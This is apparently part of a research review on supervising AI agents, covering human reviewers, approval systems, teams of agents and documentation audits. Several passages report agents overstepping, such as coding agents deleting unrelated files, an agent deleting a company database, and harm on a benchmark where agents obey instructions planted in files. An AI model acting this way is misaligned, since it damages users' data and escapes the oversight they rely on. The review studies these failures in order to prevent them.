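*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

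The losses were in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the combination slightly outperformed the better of the two (g = 0.19). But there were only 34 such results, and the gain could be due to chance.

It also mattered who was better to begin with. Combinations gained when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and lost when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for both of these tasks:

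| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. If so, human review will improve accuracy less as agents become better at tasks than their supervisors.

These results are some evidence against approval prompts, because approving a deletion is a decision task. But in more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, and could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A reviewer who can only accept or reject an agent's action has less power to do harm. Rejecting a sound action usually just wastes time, and accepting a bad one leaves the shop no worse off than if it had no reviewer. Such a reviewer could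 still make the shop less safe indirectly, if managers gave the agent wider permissions because they believed somebody was checking. The experiments also mostly measured average performance, in which a disastrous mistake can count the same as any other.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update of the 2024 analysis, does not support the idea that the loss is disappearing as AI improves. This had been possible because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The update covered 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI alone, they again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).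 AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but a large Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews, shows that such a division can work. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's other group, an AI system estimated each woman's risk, and only the highest-risk scans were read by a second radiologist. With the AI helping to direct the radiologists' checking, that group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

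People and AI can also correct each other when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that mixed people and AI systems did better than either alone. A reviewer who sees an agent's proposal before forming a view may adopt the agent's mistake and lose this advantage.

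### Whether supervisors lose their skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The system was on some days and off others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

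The study was observational, so other changes at the same time might explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time.

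The patients may also have differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which would happen if those centres had just had an unusually good few months.

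A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
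| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' gain while they had AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69, which is below that interval, so a drop that large is unlikely to have occurred in Norway, though the two studies counted different growths. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and all had gained practice by then, either of which could hide a loss.

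Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might occur only while doctors still use AI on other days, and fade once they stop. In that case, the doctors had become less careful when the AI was off, rather than losing an ability. They were already alternating between working with and without AI, much as programmers are advised to do with their agents. If AI did cause the drop in the doctors' performance, alternating was not enough to prevent it.

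### Tests of remedies

One proposed remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other designs in an experiment with 199 people, which Jarmak counts as strong evidence for friction. The task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs led people to follow less wrong advice than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but people liked them less.

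The evidence from medicine is weaker. The doctors in the skin disease study had to answer first, but still often gave up correct answers when a source seemed to support the system's wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

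Deciding first can also use up most of the time an agent saves. At the online shop, identifying the test accounts is most of the job, and the programmer would have to do it before seeing the agent's list. Classifying a random sample of 20 accounts would be faster but would often miss a mistake that affected only a few customers.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six fictional patients. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. To show the model's uncertainty, the trial gave half the doctors its accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

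By contrast, the 2024 meta-analysis found that displaying an AI's confidence made no significant difference. The trial's result may differ because its traffic light came from three language models of different families, so it was closer to a second opinion than to a model's estimate of its own accuracy. The light would still be green if all three models made the same error. The trial also tested both signals together, so it is unclear which one helped.

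Experiments on explaining an AI's advice have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The 2026 meta-analysis found that working with an AI improved on people's performance alone by more when the AI gave an explanation. Both results could be true if explanations make advice more persuasive, since that would help when the advice is right and harm when it is wrong.

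Training does not seem to be enough. The doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after their course, though the study had no untrained group and so can't show how much the course helped. An experiment published by Linda Skitka and colleagues in 2000 did compare trained and untrained people. Those who learned about automation bias were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid, but just as likely to miss a problem when the aid gave no warning. In the same experiment, crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. This is a reason not to assume that a second reviewer will catch half of what the first one misses.

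Skitka's group also tested accountability. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with an automated aid than students who were not accountable for either. But in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference, although pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation made fewer errors. Naming a person as responsible for an agent may therefore achieve little by itself, especially if that person has no time to check its work.

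Planting known errors addresses the rarity of real ones. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. In a 2007 series of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but a short period of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback kept people accurate for a while after targets became rare again.

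The same experiments suggest that people become less willing to report targets when they are rare, rather than less able to see them. Restoring that willingness reduces misses but increases false alarms. Adding five planted errors to every 100 real prompts also increases the reviewer's work by 5%. If planted errors are easier to recognise than an agent's real mistakes, they can also overstate how well the reviewer catches errors.

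### A reviewer with too many prompts

In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth argues that supervisors who have too much to check and those who have too little to do need almost opposite remedies. Planting errors for reviewers to find might keep a bored reviewer alert, but it adds to the work of one who is already overloaded. Hallsworth also cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue.

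The following example uses invented numbers throughout. Suppose that the online shop's agents take 20,000 actions a month, of which 100 are harmful. One reviewer has 100 minutes a day for approval prompts, on 20 working days a month. The software ranks actions by risk and asks about the riskiest first, so the first few prompts cover most of the harmful actions. The number that get through is

harmful actions × (1 − c × d),

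where c is the share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches.

| Prompts a day | Time for each | Harmful actions that trigger a prompt | Detection rate | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 minutes | 60 | 90% | 54 | 46 |
| 100 | 1 minute | 90 | 70% | 63 | 37 |
| 400 | 15 seconds | 98 | 40% | 39 | 61 |
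| 1,000 | 6 seconds | 100 | 15% | 15 | 85 |

A manager who assumed that the reviewer would always catch 90% of harmful actions would ask the reviewer about every action and expect 10 harmful ones to get through, but in this example 85 would. The shop does best with 100 prompts a day, though 37 harmful actions still get through.

Hiring more reviewers would help only slightly. The shop would need 300 more hours of review a month to spend a full minute on each of 1,000 daily prompts. If the detection rate depended only on the time per prompt, the reviewers would then catch 70 harmful actions a month, seven more than one person catches with 100 prompts a day. A better risk ranking could achieve almost as much without any extra review time. If the 100 actions ranked riskiest each day included 98 of the month's harmful actions instead of 90, the single reviewer would catch about 69.

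## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change its surroundings

Overloaded reviewers are one reason to let software approve some of an agent's actions. Software approval also allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can give one model the same tasks with and without a safeguard and count the failures each time. If failure were a property of the model alone, the two counts would differ only by chance, so comparing them tests the sociotechnical claim more directly than accident reports or surveys can.

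Even a short statement in the instructions can change how often an agent oversteps. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often coding agents given harmless requests did something nobody had asked for, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never did so when the request spelled out what it was authorised to do, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. The paper concludes that the agent had been matching the wording of the statement instead of working out the limits of the task. A deployer who relies on such statements therefore needs every user to include one.

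### An approver that knows what a command did

Programmers often clear out old build files with the command "make clean". What the command deletes depends on a file in the project, so it might remove only the old build files or the source code as well. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell which. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that finds out by running the command first:

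1. The agent proposes a command, and Caper saves a snapshot of the isolated container where the agent works.
2. Caper runs the command there with the network switched off and records what happens.
3. It condenses the recording, typically about 60 kilobytes, into a report of about one kilobyte that lists changed files, reads of passwords and attempted connections.
4. A separate language model, the approver, compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
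5. If the approver allows the command, its results stand. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try something safer.

One test used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of programming requests that can cause harm if an agent carries them out naively. The agent used GLM-5.3-Flash in every condition. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approver, 14.8% to 18.8% with five existing approvers that judge a command from text, and 6.7% with Caper.

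The researchers also built a benchmark of 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, so blocking the twin is always a mistake. On this benchmark they varied what the approver received:

| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
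|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | None |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Both, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Both, plus the report of observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approver allowed less than half as much harm with the report as without it. The report's larger benefit was that it stopped the approver from blocking harmless work, because programmers would soon switch off a safeguard that blocked six in ten harmless commands. Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the difference was only four tasks.

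In one task, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool. Claude Code's automated check allowed the command, and the tool copied the project but also overwrote a source file. Caper's report showed that the file had shrunk from 29 bytes to 11 and contained only the comment "removed". The approver blocked the command because it went beyond deployment, and the agent then copied the files itself without damaging the source.

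The added delay and cost were small. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 seconds without it, and the sandbox added about half a second to each command it allowed. Model use cost 1.9 cents a task instead of 1.7. The larger drawback was unfinished work. On SABER, the share of tasks completed without harm fell from 57.4% with no approver to 48.6% with Caper. Wu, Chen and colleagues report that safe outcomes held steady, but they count a task as safe if the agent declines it or stops to ask the user.

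Who receives the information also seems to matter. Another system, YoloFS, shows the agent which files changed after each command and leaves it to undo any damage. On the benchmark with hidden harm, 35.3% of dangerous tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 7.8% with Caper. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 YoloFS runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. The comparison is imperfect because YoloFS ran inside Claude Code, while the main version of Caper used a simpler set-up.

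Caper can undo only what happens inside its container. At PocketOS, the agent sent its deletion command to another company's servers, so Caper's report would have shown an attempted connection to Railway but not the missing database. The approver would have had to recognise the danger from the command itself, as a text-based system would. A malicious tool could also behave well in the sandbox and cause damage later, which neither benchmark tests.

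The approver is also a language model, so the experiment adds both a procedure and a second model to the system. When the researchers used a weaker approver, the report still reduced the share of harmless twins blocked, from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report therefore prevented harm only when the approver could judge it well. Jarmak describes a similar pattern across research on coding agents, where improving one part of a system often fails to improve the final result.

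### Teams of agents

Builders sometimes divide a task among several agents, each with a role such as planner, programmer or tester. This gives researchers an organisation that they can redesign in an afternoon. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts examine records of how seven such systems handled more than 200 tasks. The experts developed categories from the failures they found instead of starting from a fixed list. Several of them then labelled the same records independently and revised the definitions where they disagreed, until agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. The result was 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

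- Specification problems, about 42% of failures: an agent disregards the task's requirements or its own role, repeats steps, or continues after it should have stopped.
- Misalignment between agents, about 37%: agents ignore one another's contributions, withhold information or fail to ask for clarification.
- Verification problems, about 21%: the team stops too early, or checks its work badly or not at all.

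These groups describe where a failure became visible, which may differ from its cause. An agent that disregards its role may have had vague instructions, or a model too weak to follow clear ones. The researchers therefore redesigned two of the teams while keeping the model the same.

In ChatDev, agents play the staff of a software company. The system originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). Clearer roles, which stopped junior agents from ending discussions that a senior agent should have closed, raised this to 11 (34.4%). A new structure, which sent work back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that it met the reviewers' demands, raised it to 13 (40.6%). With so few tasks, luck could explain much of the gain, and the best version still failed more than half of them.

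The other team solved mathematics problems. The researchers tried more detailed instructions with a verification step, and separately a new structure in which only a dedicated verifier could end the discussion:

| Model | Original team | Better instructions | New structure with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

Changing the model barely affected the original team's performance, whereas better instructions raised performance by about five percentage points with either model. The verifier clearly helped only with GPT-4o, so a deployer can't assume that a structure that works with one model will work with another.

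These teams all shared a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep their information private, as agents from different companies would, and adds failures that the earlier categories don't include. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared team structures on a larger scale. They ran nine models on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and programming, with the same tools, instructions and total computing budget for each structure. The average results were:

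| Structure | How the agents work | Tasks failed | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 53.4% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Several work alone, and their outputs are joined without comparison | 63.0% | 11.4 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and checks the work | 53.7% | 27.7 |
| Decentralised | The agents debate with one another | 52.3% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct discussion | 54.8% | 44.3 |

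Teams whose members checked one another's work failed less often than those that did not, but on average they did no better than one agent working alone. Kim and colleagues also report that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the records of each run, of how coordination failures compound, not ratios of failed tasks. In the table, independent teams failed 1.18 times as many tasks as a single agent.

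The averages hide large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, a centralised team succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning game based on Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and independent teams only 17.0%. Making a wall there might take three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team would assign one agent to research a recipe that was available instantly and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

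### Better models or better surroundings

The Caper experiments allow a rough comparison, because the researchers also ran a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, without an approver:

| Set-up | Harm on SABER | Harm on the hidden-harm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no approver | 52.7% | 91.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, no approver | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash with Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |

On SABER, changing the model reduced harm by 33 percentage points, and adding Caper reduced it by another 13. On the hidden-harm tasks, changing the model reduced harm by about 20 points and Caper by about 64. The difference makes sense because many SABER tasks depend on the agent's own judgement, such as whether it obeys an instruction planted in a file. In the hidden-harm tasks, the danger lies inside a tool, and even a careful model may have no sign of it before running the command. The researchers did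 not test DeepSeek-V3.2 with Caper, so it is unclear whether a worse model would gain more from it.

Most other comparisons measure how many tasks an agent completes rather than how much harm it does. They separate the effect of the model from that of its scaffold, or harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed coding results for models that had run in at least two scaffolds. Differences between models accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, differences between scaffolds for 14%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold for 5%. One scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result but GPT-4o one of its worst, which fits Trist's view that technology and organisation have to suit each other.

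Other studies give different proportions. On the scientific tasks in *DeltaScience* (2026), changing the scaffold around one model gained 11.0 points out of 100, about twice as much as changing the model within a scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds and found that the model explained 2.7% of the variation in which tasks succeeded and the scaffold 0.3%. The task accounted for most of the explained variation. These proportions depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers compare. If they test a very good model against a very bad one in two similar scaffolds, the model will seem to matter more.

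The coding benchmark also recorded 13 trials in which an agent rebuilt part of a program with one version of a software tool, and the grading system, which used another version, then crashed. Counting these crashes as the model's failures would mean blaming it for a mismatch in the test.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a large effect of surroundings. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds. Across 60,112 scored answers, the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation. Two scaffolds changed average safety by less than one percentage point. The third, which split each question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently because most of the copies never received the multiple-choice options.

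But these benchmarks test how models answer questions, such as whether they show bias or agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Permissions and backups cannot affect such a score, because the model takes no actions. The averages also hid opposite effects. On the same test of excessive agreement with users, the question-splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras therefore recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold, which the sociotechnical argument also supports.

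### Whether stronger models need less around them

In the study of team structures, adding agents tended to help only when a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time. Above that level, the overhead of coordination usually outweighed the team's gains. Many current models score far above 45% on these benchmarks, so a deployer who adds agents to improve reliability may now reduce it.

Evidence about scaffolds is less consistent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success on a coding benchmark ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, another newer model, scored 68% in a scaffold built for coding and 34% in a general one. A good model may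 do well in several well-designed scaffolds and still do badly in an unsuitable one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) treats how a model's ability relates to the effect of its scaffold as an open question.

These results do not show that stronger models need fewer safeguards against harm. Suppose an approver stops two-thirds of harmful actions. If an agent would cause harm in 20% of tasks, the approver prevents about 13 harmful outcomes per 100 tasks. If a better agent would cause harm in 2%, the approver prevents about 1.3, even though it still stops two-thirds of harmful actions. But deployers tend to give better agents more access and longer jobs. If a company goes from 100 tasks a month to 1,000 when it adopts the better agent, the approver again prevents about 13 harmful outcomes a month.

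### What benchmarks leave out

The benchmarks don't include deadlines, managers who widen the agent's permissions before a holiday, or programmers who switch off the approver because it has held up a release. Each task starts from a fresh copy, so the gradual drift that Rasmussen described has no time to develop. The approvers and coordinators are also software, so the experiments don't capture how a human reviewer's error rate changes with workload and practice. The experiments are much more realistic than the formal check of the calendar agent, because real models took real actions, but they test the technical parts of the surroundings better than the social parts.

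Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lasted for months and involved real customers. In its first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose stock and set prices. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling things below cost.

For the second phase, Anthropic required Claudius to follow procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before answering, instead of immediately promising a low price and quick delivery. Prices and waiting times went up but became more realistic. New tools also let Claudius see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss became rare, and Anthropic counts the procedures among the most effective changes.

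Adding a supervisor was less successful. A second agent acted as chief executive, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The supervisor approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It used the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, both agents were ready to agree, until another employee told them that US law forbids such contracts. Caper's approver had the advantages of being a different model from the agent and having evidence about what the agent's command had done.

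Project Vend can't show how much the procedures contributed. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions and added tools, and there was no clear boundary between the two phases. Employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for bargains, which made them easier customers. Anthropic could have learned more by keeping one model for several months and requiring the research procedure only in randomly chosen weeks.

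## Documentation: what it should record and whether it changes anything

Anthropic could not tell which of its changes had improved its shop agent. To learn from such changes, a company needs at least a record of what it changed and when. Most of the documents researchers have proposed for AI systems describe a dataset or a model and leave out the workplace where people use the system.

### Datasheets, model cards, system cards and safety cases

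Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet of operating limits. A datasheet covers why someone collected the data, what the data contain, how they were gathered, which uses suit them and who maintains them. A programmer building a fraud detector might learn from the datasheet that every transaction in the dataset came from a single country.

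A model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed in 2019, is a short summary of a trained model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card is a builder's published account of a whole system's abilities, tests, limits and safeguards, so it should also cover the filters and tools around the model.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to prepare them since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. Suppose that the online shop wants to show that its agent's clean-ups will permanently destroy customers' records less than once in 20 years. From shop A's invented figures for yearly clean-ups, wrong lists, mistaken approvals and failed restores, the expected number of permanent losses is

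100 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.03 a year,

or one in about 33 years. Each number needs its own evidence, such as runs on a practice copy, planted wrong lists and restore drills. The shop must also give a reason to believe that a deletion which gets past the reviewer is no more likely than others to damage the backup.

Kroll and colleagues value this format because an organisation using it must make limited claims and can assign people to challenge them. A critic at the shop might point out that every restore drill had used a small deletion. The case would lapse if the shop let the agent issue refunds, because the argument covers only clean-ups.

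### A record for one invented agent

The builder's model card for the shop's agent might contain this much: "General-purpose language model for programming and office work. Completes 80% of tasks on a coding benchmark. May misread ambiguous requests. Have a person review irreversible actions." The builder writes one card for all its customers, so it cannot include who reviews deletions at this shop or where the backups are. The shop has to record that itself:

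| Entry | What the shop wrote |
|---|---|
| Task | Remove test accounts from the customer database when a programmer asks. No refunds, emails or changes to orders. |
| Model and instructions | Model version of 3 November. The shop's own instruction file, last reviewed on 5 November. No downloaded instructions. |
| Access | Can read accounts and orders. Can delete one approved list with a login that then expires. Tested on 6 November: this login could not delete a backup. |
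| Changes to access | Only the head of engineering may widen access, for seven days at most. No exceptions are open. |
| Supervisor | The programmer on duty, with no more than 25 prompts a day. Duty programmers caught 14 of 20 planted wrong lists in October. |
| Stopping | Anyone on duty may cancel the agent's login without asking. Tested on 6 November: took 40 seconds. |
| Recovery | Nightly backup with a different provider. Last restored on 10 November, in 50 minutes. |
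| Known failures | Listed real customers in 2 of 100 practice runs, both times because employees shop with their work addresses. |
| Incidents and near misses | 14 October: 37 of 412 listed accounts had paid orders. The supervisor rejected the list. Prompts now show paid orders. |
| Next review | When the model, instructions, tools or access change, and by 1 March at the latest. |

The access entry records a test result because people often know only what a login is for. If someone at PocketOS had described its token from memory, they would probably have written that it managed web domains and left out that it could delete the database.

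The entry on changes to access names a person, which would fill the kind of gap Carlucci and colleagues found when they looked for the owners of control actions in AI companies' public documents. The entry on the supervisor is more useful than a statement that a human reviews every deletion, because readers can see that reviewers miss about three wrong lists in ten and that the shop therefore depends heavily on its backup. With only 20 planted lists, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

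A record like this would also help an attacker, so the shop has good reason to keep most of it private. Audits of published documents therefore can't show how many deployers keep such records internally.

### What companies publish

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was an early large audit of Hugging Face, where people share AI models. On 1 October 2022, the site had 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Most cards had a section on training (74.3%), but far fewer had one on limitations (17.4%) or evaluation (15.4%). Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

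Software identified these sections by searching the cards for keywords, so the percentages show which topics people covered but not how well. The rarest section, on environmental impact, was in only 639 cards, and model-building software seems to have written 542 of those. People may be more likely to keep a record up to date if software fills in what it can. At the shop, software could fill in the agent's current permissions and the date of the last restore, though someone would still have to decide whether both were acceptable.

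The models in that audit predate today's agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It looked for public information on 45 topics for each agent, eight of them about safety, and found none for 135 of the resulting 240 safety entries (56%). That share was highest for agents that businesses configure for their own work (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%).

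Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Only four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card specific to the agent. Other builders relied on documents about the underlying model or published none. Stop controls were documented more often. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could run on their own did not.

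HubSpot's agents, which are included in the index, show why a builder's document can't cover deployment. HubSpot makes business software and lets customers create agents from templates. These agents ask for approval by default, but customers can let some run in the background without it, so even a complete account from HubSpot would leave out whether a particular customer's agent asks before it acts. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product that neither company fully sees, because HubSpot cannot foresee every customer's use and the customer cannot inspect the model.

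*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies that build the underlying models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked.

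| Audit | Sample | Safety tests | Use and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 model cards, October 2022 | 15.4% had an evaluation section, which might cover only performance | 17.4% had a limitations section |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents, December 2025 | 5 at most disclosed internal safety results, and 3 had documented outside testing | 20 had a documented way to stop the agent |
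| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 2025 | 4 reported risk tests done before release | Companies met 25% of criteria on usage data and 29% on impact, on average |

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024, but the drop does not measure a decline in openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the 2025 index was the first to change the original criteria. Of its 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The seven companies that prepared their own reports tended to score higher than the six whose reports the researchers compiled.

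Auditors can also overlook what a company has published. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search for the six companies that had not prepared reports. For each company, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 questions, although it also returned irrelevant material. Staufer and colleagues also used a language model to check their entries and invited companies to correct them, but only four replied with substantive comments.

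None of these audits measured harm. IBM's score of 95 shows that it discloses far more than its competitors, but not whether its products are safer. A company could raise its score by publishing a risk test that its product had failed.

### Documents that agents read

Some documents affect an agent directly because the agent loads them as instructions. An agent skill, for example, is a reusable set of instructions for a type of task, such as publishing a new version of a program. People share and copy skills widely, so a line one person writes can affect how thousands of others supervise their agents.

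In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public code collections. They looked for lines that loosened human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without asking, and lines that tightened it, such as an instruction to wait for approval before deploying. The same words can do either, so "Push without confirmation" loosens oversight in a list of steps but tightens it under the heading "Never".

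A keyword search found lines that might concern oversight. The first author labelled or reviewed 2,097 of them by hand, and a language model also labelled 1,000 of those. The researchers then built a classifier to label the remaining lines. They found at least one loosening line in 5.8% of skills, about 88,000, and at least one tightening line in 16.9%. In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of loosening lines applied unconditionally, and the others applied only in certain situations, such as automated tests.

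Many of the loosening lines are probably harmless. The most common type has the agent run a command with an option that skips prompts, which might only mean answering "yes" in advance when installing a routine package. But the keyword search probably found only about a third of all loosening lines (95% confidence interval 14% to 75%), so the true number of skills with such lines may be much higher.

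Loosening lines were more common where a mistake could do more damage. Among skills with any wording about oversight, 38.8% of those that used administrator powers had a loosening line, compared with 16.7% of the others. This was partly because the more powerful skills had more oversight wording of both kinds. When Sanko and Tian compared skills with similar amounts of this wording, those with administrator powers still had 1.74 times the odds of a loosening line and were less likely to have a tightening one. Skills that save changes to a shared code repository were an exception, with twice the odds of a tightening line, perhaps because programmers have long known how easily a careless change can overwrite a colleague's work.

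About 93% of edited copies of skills left the original's oversight instructions unchanged, and 960 different lines accounted for half of all the lines in circulation that loosened oversight. Correcting a few popular skills could therefore help many people, provided that they update their copies. A deployer that lets staff download skills also lets strangers influence when its agents ask for approval, which is why the shop's record has an entry for instructions.

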